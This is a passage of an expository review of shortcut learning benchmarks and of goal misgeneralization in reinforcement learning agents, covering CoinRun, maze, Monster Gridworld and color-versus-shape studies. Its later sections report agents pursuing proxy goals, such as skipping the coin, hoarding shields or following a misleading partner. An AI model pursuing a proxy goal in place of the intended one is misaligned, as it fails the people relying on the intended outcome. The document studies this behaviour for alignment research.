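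Suppose red and green are equally common, and color matches the label in 90 percent of training pictures but 10 percent of test pictures. For each color, the probability of each of the two labels changes by 0.8, for a total of 1.6. Each color has a weight of √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so the integral is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.6. The correlation shift is half of that, or 0.8. The diversity shift is zero, because neither color is new.

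Because nobody can list all the features of a photograph, Ye and colleagues estimate diversity shift and correlation shift. They train a network to tell whether an example and its label came from the training or the test data, then apply the formulas to the features it learns. For colored MNIST with the reversal above, the estimated correlation shift was 0.67, somewhat below the exact value. When they kept the color correlation the same but added blue to the test pictures, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93 and the correlation shift was zero.

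Most of the datasets examined had mainly one kind of shift. For the wildlife photographs and the hospital tissue slides, it was diversity shift. There is no particular reason to expect a method that handles a reversed shortcut to help with an unfamiliar forest or staining process, so these datasets are poor places to look for the benefit seen on colored MNIST.

Colored MNIST can instead be compared with CelebA and NICO (the predecessor of NICO++), which Ye and colleagues also classed as correlation shifts. Both use real photographs, but researchers chose how to divide them into environments. The table shows test accuracy in percent for ordinary training and some of the 15 special methods.

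| Method | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 |
| VREx | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
| MMD | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 |
| Ordinary training | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| RSC | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 |

IRM doubled ordinary training's accuracy on colored MNIST but scored nearly two points below it on CelebA, and its gain of about one point on NICO was within the margin of error. Across all 16 methods, colored MNIST scores have a correlation of 0.08 with NICO scores and −0.07 with CelebA scores. Colored MNIST was therefore a poor predictor of results on the other two datasets, even though all three have the same kind of shift. Noise may hide a weak relation on NICO, where standard errors were often one or two points. Ye and colleagues also used a much simpler network for the digits than for the photographs, so the datasets aren't the only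 difference.

These results are for methods that are told which environment each example came from. Group DRO treated each environment as a group here. Sagawa and colleagues instead gave it a label for every combination of hair color and gender in CelebA, and it greatly raised worst-group accuracy. A method that carries over when developers have labeled the shortcut may therefore fail when they have recorded only where the data came from.

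### Two explanations of ordinary training's success

One explanation is that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. It is based on a pattern called *accuracy on the line*, in which models that do better on the original distribution also do better on the shifted one. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports strong correlations of this kind for many models, including on satellite images and wildlife photographs from WILDS. If models often gained accuracy from shortcuts that failed after the shift, the best models on the original data should frequently be among the worst on the shifted data.

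Formally, accuracy is on the line if there are numbers *a* and ε such that every model *f* satisfies

|Φ⁻¹(original accuracy of *f*) − *a* × Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy of *f*)| ≤ ε,

with *a* positive and ε small. The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where a gain of one point is harder to achieve. It turns 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into about 1 and 97.7 percent into about 2, so an improvement from 84 to 97.7 percent counts as much as one from 50 to 84.

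The pattern has exceptions. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, found several real datasets where higher accuracy on the original data went with lower accuracy on the shifted data. They were responding to earlier comparisons in which this reversal had never appeared.

The other explanation is that most natural benchmarks don't test for harmful shortcuts. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* calls a benchmark misspecified if its shift doesn't make the shortcuts harmful. On such a benchmark, a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well, so ordinary training easily beats the alternatives.

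A simplified version of colored MNIST shows what a well-specified test requires. Suppose each classifier follows color on a random share *s* of the pictures and shape on the rest. Shape is right 75 percent of the time everywhere. Color is right 90 percent of the time in the original data and with probability *r* after the shift. Then

original accuracy = 0.75 + 0.15 × *s*;

shifted accuracy = 0.75 + (*r* − 0.75) × *s*.

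Relying more on color always raises original accuracy. If *r* is 0.8, a classifier that uses only color falls from 90 to 80 percent, but it still beats one that uses only shape, which stays at 75. Classifiers with higher original accuracy therefore still have higher accuracy after the shift, even though the shortcut has become less reliable. If *r* is 0.1, the color classifier falls to 10 percent, and the classifiers with the highest original accuracy are now the worst. The reversal begins when *r* drops below 0.75, because color is then less reliable than shape.

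An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, similarly argues that, in general, a test is reliable when the non-causal correlations reverse or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. It also shows that benchmarks with such a reversal don't have a strong positive correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

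The misspecification paper checked leading datasets, including many from DomainBed and WILDS. Most still had accuracy on the line, and only a few qualified as well specified. The paper recommends looking for natural events that change a correlation, such as a pandemic. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the researchers also found that spurious correlations are a concern in CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or not.

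Whether "misspecified" is a fair description depends on what the benchmark is for. Someone who wants to know how a classifier will do at the next hospital should test it on data from other hospitals, even if no shortcut reverses there, and if ordinary training does best on that data, it is the right choice for that hospital. But the same data shows very little about whether a method removes shortcuts, because there is no shortcut failure for the method to fix. The lack of gains in DomainBed is therefore only weak evidence that the methods don't work, though it gives no reason to think they do.

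Both explanations could be partly right. The datasets in WILDS and DomainBed are not a random sample of the situations in which people use models, so even if most of them contain no harmful shortcut, we can't infer how often one occurs in practice.

### Reversals inside the shifted data

In the simplified example, classifiers differed only in how much they used the shortcut. Real models also differ in general skill, and greater skill tends to raise accuracy on both distributions. A strong overall correlation could therefore hide a large group of examples on which relying on a shortcut lowers accuracy.

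Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups with a method called OODSelect. They trained hundreds or thousands of varied models on each dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then searched for a subset of a chosen size *S* on which models with higher original accuracy did worse. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so OODSelect gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimize

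correlation(original accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ × (*S* − sum of the weights)².

λ controls how strictly the search keeps to the chosen size. Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal. The table shows the largest reversed subset they list for each dataset.

| Dataset | Shifted examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
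| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Only the X-ray subset clearly makes up more than half of the shifted data. The correlation between original and shifted accuracy was 0.86 across all the shifted X-rays but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000, so the other 16,433 must account for the difference. For every point that a better model loses on the subset, it must gain more than 3.3 points on the other X-rays for its overall accuracy to rise.

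Choosing examples after seeing the results can easily reverse two models' ranking. Suppose model A's original accuracy is 80 percent and model B's is 90 percent. Of four shifted pictures, A gets pictures 1 and 2 right and B gets 2, 3 and 4 right, so B is better overall. But on pictures 1 and 2 alone, A scores 100 percent and B scores 50. One picture that the weaker model happened to get right and the better one got wrong is enough to cause this reversal, even if neither model uses a shortcut.

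Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this mainly by using one set of models to choose the subsets and another to measure the correlation. A coincidence in the first set should disappear in the second, but the reversals remained. They also remained, though their strength changed, when the two sets came from different families of architectures. Similar networks tend to make similar mistakes, so testing on new networks of the same kind isn't a fully independent check.

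In other checks, random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect had not simply collected hard cases. A rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few unusual models, gave similar results. OODSelect's subsets of different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance, although each was selected separately.

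According to the X-ray records, the subset had about the same share of scans without any finding as the full set (39 versus 38 percent), but a larger share in a category of less common conditions of the lung's lining (68 versus 61 percent). Models that improved overall did worse on patients with these conditions. Most of the other datasets have no such records. The researchers asked AI models to describe how the selected pictures differed from the rest, but the descriptions were too inconsistent to be reliable.

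These checks make coincidence an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that shortcuts cause the reversals, because the hospitals might also label their scans differently. Slides for *On the Limits of Cross-Domain Generalization in Automated X-Ray Prediction* (2020) compare different sets of labels for the same X-rays and report poor agreement. If the test hospital systematically used a different standard for what counts as a finding, a model that had learned the original standard more accurately could be marked wrong more often. Random labeling errors wouldn't have this effect. Salaudeen and colleagues are suitably cautious in the published abstract, writing that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples, whereas an earlier version had "is often".

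Even so, OODSelect weakens the argument that harmful shortcuts must be rare because in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy usually rise together. Researchers could also test the mitigation methods on its reversed subsets and see whether the ranking resembles the one on Waterbirds or colored MNIST. Salaudeen and colleagues released the subsets, but their experiments compare models and don't rank methods for removing shortcuts.

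### Known shortcuts in natural data

Natural datasets with an identified shortcut avoid much of this ambiguity. One example is the pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognize hospitals. Stanford HAI describes another, from a 2019 study of collapsed lungs. Many of the scans that showed a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube does well on such data but can miss untreated patients, who most need to be identified.

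Like the background in Waterbirds, the tube is visible and usually appears with the label, so the model can use it. A constructed benchmark correctly predicts this kind of failure. It is less useful for predicting how large the failure will be, because hospital data also changes in other ways. *On the Limits of Cross-Domain Generalization in Automated X-Ray Prediction* gives results for scans from Maryland and Spain, measured as the chance that a model scores a random scan with a condition above one without it.

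| Condition | Score in Maryland | Score in Spain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.73 | 0.83 | +0.10 |
| Consolidation | 0.82 | 0.91 | +0.09 |
| Mass | 0.88 | 0.89 | +0.01 |
| Nodule | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| Infiltration | 0.73 | 0.60 | −0.13 |

The scores for infiltration and nodules are lower in Spain, but those for pneumonia and consolidation are higher. A lower score could come from a lost shortcut or from different patients, equipment or labels. Without more information, a benchmark designer wouldn't know which cause to reproduce.

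Even when a shortcut is correctly identified, there may be others. Li and colleagues, who created UrbanCars, found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. They named this the Whac-A-Mole dilemma.

UrbanCars shows why this can happen. In its training data, a rule based on either shortcut alone, the background or the object, is 95 percent accurate. If a method reweights the data so that the background matches the label only half the time, the background rule drops to 50 percent accuracy, while the object rule stays at 95 percent. Training then strongly favors using the object instead.

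Worst-group accuracy doesn't reveal the switch if researchers group the pictures by type of car and background but not by object. Suppose the pictures have the same proportions as the training set. The object then matches the car in 95 percent of the pictures in each of the four groups, so a network that ignores the car and looks only at the object would have a worst-group accuracy of 95 percent and appear almost completely successful.

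This is a serious problem for predictions from datasets with a single shortcut, because natural photographs can contain several, including ones nobody expected, such as the watermark on pictures of cartons. A method may beat others on Waterbirds by stopping the classifier from relying on the only shortcut there. The same method could make a classifier trained on natural photographs switch from a shortcut its developers know about to one they don't.

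### Training on some shortcuts to avoid others

Developers can't list every shortcut, so it would help if models could learn to avoid shortcuts in general. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can do this. In a typical example, a model given a picture of a person walking with ski poles answers that the person is skiing.

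To build the SpuriVerse benchmark, researchers began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 11,225 of them wrong and attributed 1,717 of these errors to a shortcut. Human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of these, the researchers used an image generator to make ten pictures with the suspected shortcut and ten without. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the shortcut present. The benchmark contains the 124 original questions and 1,240 generated pictures with shortcuts.

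The selection produces better evidence about shortcuts than a set of ordinary errors would, because it compares similar scenes with and without the suspected cue. But it can't show how common shortcuts are, because it would miss any that GPT-4o couldn't name or that people couldn't see. The 194 accepted cases are 1.7 percent of GPT-4o's errors, but the true share could be much larger.

None of the 15 models tested got more than 37.9 percent of the original questions right, while random guessing would get 40.7. On other questions from the same tests, they scored between 64 and 85 percent. The low scores partly reflect the choice of questions, especially for GPT-4o, which had already got all of them wrong. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current systems. Asking a model to list possible shortcuts and then ignore them helped moderately, raising the score of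 one smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7b, from 37.9 to 51.6 percent.

The researchers then fine-tuned two models, training them further on new examples that covered some types of shortcut, and held back other types for testing. The table shows accuracy in percent on the original questions about the held-back shortcuts and on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen shortcuts | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen shortcuts | Qwen, ordinary questions |
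|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Original shortcut questions | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Generated shortcut pictures | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated and ordinary | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Training on generated pictures more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on real pictures with shortcuts it had not trained on, which is some of the more encouraging evidence that constructed data can help with natural data. The comparison with ordinary questions shows that extra practice alone doesn't explain the gain. The test is small, though, with only about 25 original questions in the held-back fifth.

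The loss on ordinary questions was also large, at 14 points for Qwen and nearly 17 for Llama. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models had relied on shortcuts for part of their normal performance. The training may also have taught them a new shortcut. In every generated training picture, a prominent cue pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could do well by rejecting the most obvious answer. This would work on unseen examples from SpuriVerse, which the researchers selected for their misleading cues, but it would fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

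Testing the fine-tuned models on the generated pictures without the shortcut would help distinguish these explanations. A model that had learned to examine the whole scene should do well on them, while one that had learned to distrust the obvious answer should do worse than before fine-tuning. Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered about half of the lost accuracy on such questions, but it lowered Llama's accuracy on unseen shortcuts by about 9 points and Qwen's by about 14. The models apparently hadn't learned to tell reliably when a prominent cue was misleading.

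Vision-language models gave different results on the subsets that OODSelect found. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested these models without any further training, models with higher accuracy on the original data also did better on the selected examples, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tissue slides. They warn against treating this as robustness, because the models had not been trained specifically on the original data. Both sets may have been unfamiliar to the models, or both may have been in their training data. A shift is defined relative to a model's training data, and researchers often don't know what that data includes for models trained on much of the web.

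## Goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning agents

An agent can score badly because it is pursuing the wrong goal or because it has lost skill. To tell which, experimenters must establish what the agent was doing as well as how badly it scored, which is harder than counting a classifier's errors.

### The formal definition

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define goal misgeneralization by comparing two goals. Let U be the intended goal and U′ the proxy goal, each a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and let a *policy* be the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Then

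- a training environment is *ambiguous* between U and U′ if, in every training situation, exactly the same policies are best for both;
- U′ *substantially diverges* from U if there is some situation in which every policy that is best for U′ does very badly on U;
- an agent *goal misgeneralizes* if its policy is best for U in training but, in new situations, is best for U′ and does very badly on U.

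In CoinRun, U rewards touching the coin and U′ rewards reaching the right end of the level. When the coin is at the end, the same runs score best on both. If the coin is on a side platform instead, the quickest run to the end misses it.

Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may produce a misgeneralizing agent if the environment is ambiguous and the method might produce any policy that performs best in training. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The result doesn't show how likely misgeneralization is, because real networks favor some policies over others.

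The definition is also stricter than most real cases, since training rarely finds the best possible policy and often includes a few exceptions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) allow for both in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible score on the intended goal. Let α be the share of such levels in training and β their share after the shift, with scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose training can end with any policy whose average score is within ε of the best. They prove that if α ≤ ε, one of those policies is best for the proxy goal after the shift and falls more than β × C short on the intended goal.

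For example, suppose 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing, and an agent pursuing the proxy goal scores 0 on these and 1 on all the others, for an average of 0.99. If training only gets within 0.02 of the best average, it may not rule out this agent. The theorem establishes only that such an agent is possible, so experiments are needed to show whether training produces one.

### Separating a wrong goal from lost skill

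Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test for whether an agent has kept its skill. It compares two explanations of the path an agent took. On one explanation, the path came from an agent heading for some goal. On the other, it came from a "device", a fixed table that links each observation to an action. Each explanation gives the path a probability:

p(path | agent) = sum over possible goals of p(path | goal) × prior probability of that goal;

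p(path | device) = sum over possible tables of p(path | table) × prior probability of that table.

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation. The same calculation shows which goal fits the paths best.

The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. When the target moved and the path still led efficiently to the old location, the path was about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. A path that wandered at random for up to 50 steps had only a 7 percent probability of coming from an agent. Both results were correct, but the researchers had scripted the paths, so they tested the formula and not a trained network. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

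The CoinRun experiment used a simpler count. It classed an agent that died or got stuck as failing through lack of skill, and one that reached the end of the level without the coin as misgeneralizing its goal.

Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if it could become good at the task with little further training compared with learning it from scratch. An agent that ignores a visible coin could meet this condition, but one whose camera doesn't show the coin could not. This condition matters for one of the best-known maze results.

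### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels, each with its own layout of obstacles and enemies. This variety taught the agent to cross levels it hadn't seen, but it didn't help the agent learn the intended goal because the coin's position never changed.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Randomizing its position in just 2 percent of levels, about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and more randomization reduced it further. Waterbirds has a higher share of exceptions, 5 percent, yet ordinary training on it still produces a network that relies on the background. The share of exceptions therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a shortcut will persist. One possible reason is that a network can memorize 240 photographs more easily than an agent can memorize routes through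 2,000 levels.

The researchers made the coin invisible to measure how often an agent that ignores it would still run into it by chance. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so they may have been slightly drawn to it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and found nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. In their version, placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels was enough for agents to find coins anywhere in new levels.

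Adding a little variety to training, which was enough in CoinRun, was not enough in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged that region. The agents continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

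Keys and Chests involves a different kind of proxy, one that helps the agent reach the intended goal. The agent needs a key to open each chest, and only opening chests brings reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and it sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that key collecting was easier to learn because keys offered more frequent signs of progress than chests.

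Even in CoinRun, "go to the end" was an imprecise description of the agent's goal. The algorithm trains an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The critic gave high estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the actor had shared the critic's proxy, the agent would have stopped at the wall, but it walked through and kept going right in all 114 episodes where it reached the wall. The actor and critic had learned different proxies from the same training, which ordinary levels would not have revealed.

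### Monsters, trees and a misleading partner

In the game examples from Shah and colleagues, a shift can occur without anyone rearranging the objects. In Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

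The researchers trained one set of agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested them on 200-step episodes. The agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although in training they had received points for apples and never for shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

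The short-episode agents didn't fully adopt the proxy goal either. They collected fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals that fit the training episodes, with the learned goal somewhere in the middle. The formal definition has one intended goal and one proxy, so it doesn't fit such mixtures well.

In Tree Gridworld, the agent changes its own environment. It earns a point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more are standing. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 29 percent with nine trees, about 9 percent with one, and one in a million with none. The agent learns continuously, without separate training and test phases. Early on, it chopped so badly that any improvement brought more reward. Once it became competent, it cleared the whole grid in most copies of the environment,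 and it learned to chop sustainably only after a long period of almost no reward. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forest never recovered.

Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization by treating everything the agent has experienced so far as its training data. This example is less convincing than the others. The agent had little experience of what happens when trees run out, and ordinary learning eventually corrected its behavior, so an equally good explanation is that it didn't yet know how the forest worked. Friedl and colleagues' definition would probably exclude this example, because the agent was never close to the best possible policy before the trees disappeared.

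The agent that follows a misleading partner past colored spheres is a clearer case, and its training helps explain the failure. In training, the expert partner sometimes dropped out partway through an episode, so the agent had to learn the route from its partner and remember it. The partner never dropped out in the test. The agent earned no reward for following in itself, but an additional training task required it to predict the partner's relative position, which may have made following easier to learn.

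### Do agents generalize by color or by shape?

The most direct evidence on whether one test can reveal an agent's goal comes from work by several teams. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time (*n* = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The agent appeared to have learned to go to the yellow object.

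Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result using more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million test episodes. They first found that shrinking the original maze images to 64 by 64 pixels made lines invisible to the agent about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. In some test levels, the agent couldn't have chosen the red line because it couldn't see it. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, those levels aren't evidence of a wrong goal.

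Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler five-by-five maze in which both objects were always visible and reachable. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determined each network's starting weights and training levels. They measured skill by episode length. Trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object, and random agents took about 96. They also found that an agent that can't see one of the objects still steps on it about 20 percent of the time on its way to the other, so they treated 80 percent as a full preference.

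Most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line, as in the original experiment. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line while others still chose the gem. They had all trained on the same task and were mostly still skillful.

The explanation is that the agent receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green one. Given a red line and a yellow gem on a black background, an agent that uses only the green grid can't detect the line, so it goes to the gem and its goal appears to be color. Given a green line and a yellow gem, the same agent can detect both and may pick the line, so its goal appears to be shape. Two tests of one agent could therefore support opposite conclusions about its goal.

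To check this explanation, the researchers measured each agent's preference between a green line and a red line, which should reflect the grid it relied on. This preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, an order that reliance on the green grid can't explain.

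Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly skillful and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If that rate is typical, a team that trains 10 agents has about a 2 percent chance of getting such an agent, and a team that trains 100 has about an 18 percent chance, so these agents will usually be absent from published results based on a few seeds.

Brown and Young concluded the opposite, that shape tended to guide the agents' choices in their mazes more than color did. They link this to *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which found that convolutional image classifiers favor shape. The architecture can't be the whole explanation, though, because the agents that chose by color in the other two studies also used convolutional networks.

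The images differed in resolution too. In Langosco and colleagues' largest mazes, which were 25 squares across, each square was less than three pixels wide in the agent's view. Brown and Young's squares were 16 pixels wide, which left much more room for a recognizable shape. The choice of shape also mattered. An agent that Brown and Young trained on a red cross later preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. If they had used only diamonds, they might have reported a preference for color.

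An older experiment suggests that the training tasks can determine whether agents generalize by color or by shape. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, rewarded agents in a simulated room for finding the object that matched a word. They also taught the agents a made-up word for an object with a unique color and shape, such as a black pencil, and then had them choose between a pencil of another color and a black object of another shape. Agents that had learned eight color words and eight shape words chose by color. Only agents that had learned 20 shape words and no color words showed a notable preference for shape. Hill and colleagues argue that image classifiers favor shape mainly because their training categories depend on it.

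Whether a reinforcement learning agent pursues color or shape therefore depends on the objects in the test, the size of the pictures, the training tasks and the random seed. A single situation that distinguishes between possible goals can show that an agent doesn't reliably pursue the intended one, but it can't identify the goal that the agent does pursue. Researchers need many different choices and several training runs to identify that goal.

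### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object in eight-by-eight mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and a small penalty for every other step. The object was one of 12 combinations of three colors and four shapes. They trained 12 agents on a single object each, then trained eight copies of each agent on a second object, one copy for each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 + 12 × 8 = 108 agents.

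For testing they added a color and two shapes that no agent had trained on, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. The researchers then gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

An object that scores 200 points more than another should be chosen over it 76 percent of the time. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between these objects. But this method predicts an agent's choices from its other choices, and it requires a great deal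 of testing.

The scores also showed that goals from earlier training persist. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of training could therefore change the result.

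Brown and Young's method for predicting this from the training sequence alone is called *latent policy gradients*. It represents an agent's preferences with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them, without training the actual network. A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose that an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and its shape, that all features start at 0, and that training raises the value of the target object to 1.4, dividing the increase equally between its color and its shape:

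| Training so far | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

After training on the red diamond, the red cross already has a value of 0.70 because it is red. Reaching 1.4 takes another 0.70, so red and cross gain 0.35 each. Diamond keeps its value, red gains value, and cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. Brown and Young observed the same effects in real agents.

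The full method lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. In general, if *w* is the list of ten numbers, φ lists the features of the training object and the matrix S describes how easily the network learns each feature, then the value of the object is φ · S*w*. Training to completion changes *w* to

*w* + [(1/τ − φ · S*w*) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ,

where 1/τ is the value at which training stops, 1.4 in the example. The researchers estimated S and τ from the behavior of 298 agents, including 190 from further training sequences in which the maze also contained a distracting object.

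With their estimates and starting values of zero, the fitted model assigns 0.97 to the cross shape and 0.47 to red after training on a red cross. After training on a red diamond, it assigns 0.80 to red and 0.63 to the diamond shape. The same model thus predicts a preference for shape after training on the cross and for color after training on the diamond.

The table compares this method with simpler ones. Each number is the gap between predicted and observed choices, so zero would be a perfect prediction.

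| Method | Training sequences left out of the fit | Fitted on one-stage training, tested on two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of training | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same, but using only the last goal | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Using the earlier goal clearly helps, but using the order adds little on average. On the data used for fitting, the method picked the preferred object in 87.7 percent of clear cases. Excluding episodes that ended without the agent reaching either object lowered this to 79.0 percent, compared with 71.7 percent for the version that used only the last goal.

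This is good evidence that an agent's goals can be partly predicted from its training, but much weaker evidence that anyone could predict them in a new environment. Every prediction concerned the same network design, training algorithm and kind of maze, and the estimates required first training and testing hundreds of similar agents. Brown and Young also used one random seed per training sequence. Averaging over many sequences should smooth out differences between seeds, but given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, an individual agent's preferences may depend partly on its seed.

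### The agent tests are constructed too

Researchers chose the shortcut in all of these experiments, a weakness they share with Waterbirds and colored MNIST. If a method did well on both Waterbirds and CoinRun, the two constructed tests would agree, but this would not show that either predicts naturally occurring failures. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples provide little information about how likely it is in practice.

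A reader asked how much adjustment the examples had needed, and one of the researchers answered from memory. The team knew from the start what failure it wanted Monster Gridworld to show, but had to adjust the game quite a bit to get clean results. At first the agent ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters faster. At another stage the agent hadn't learned to plan its path competently. Tree Gridworld began as a version of the monster game with continuous learning, but the agent typically didn't learn to collect shields. The team removed the shields, changed the task and then got it working fairly quickly. Many other ideas never became good enough to publish.

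It is hard to estimate from this account how often goal misgeneralization occurs, because the published examples are the successes from an unknown number of attempts. The account doesn't suggest that the results are spurious. Several of the difficulties were in training a competent agent, and an incompetent agent can't show goal misgeneralization. More capable systems might need less help of this kind.

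The agent that followed its partner came from another team's study of how agents learn from one another. Its tendency to follow even a bad partner arose without anyone inducing it, but became visible only when someone constructed a test in which the partner took the wrong route.

Shah and colleagues suggest a more systematic approach of varying, during testing, features that stayed fixed in training and counting what fraction lead to goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, these features might include the coin's position, its appearance and the side on which the agent starts. Brown and Young's experiment comes closest to this, since they tested every pair of objects instead of selecting pairs that produced a failure. But they chose the colors, shapes and mazes, so their results can't show how often an agent trained for practical use would learn the wrong goal.

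## Shortcut remedies applied to reinforcement learning agents

The CoinRun agent has much the same problem as a classifier trained on completely correlated data. Two rules fit its training equally well, and it learned the wrong one. A remedy for classifiers might therefore help the agent too. The most direct test so far applied the diversification method ACE to CoinRun. Other remedies for agents only resemble classifier methods.

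### ACE on CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) first reproduced the original failure in *CoinRun*. They trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 new levels with the coin placed at random.

The ACE agent started with the same kind of levels but went through several further steps:

1. During training, the researchers recorded which situations brought reward and which didn't.
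2. The agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mostly moving right, and saved images from the first 50 steps. It received no reward in these levels.
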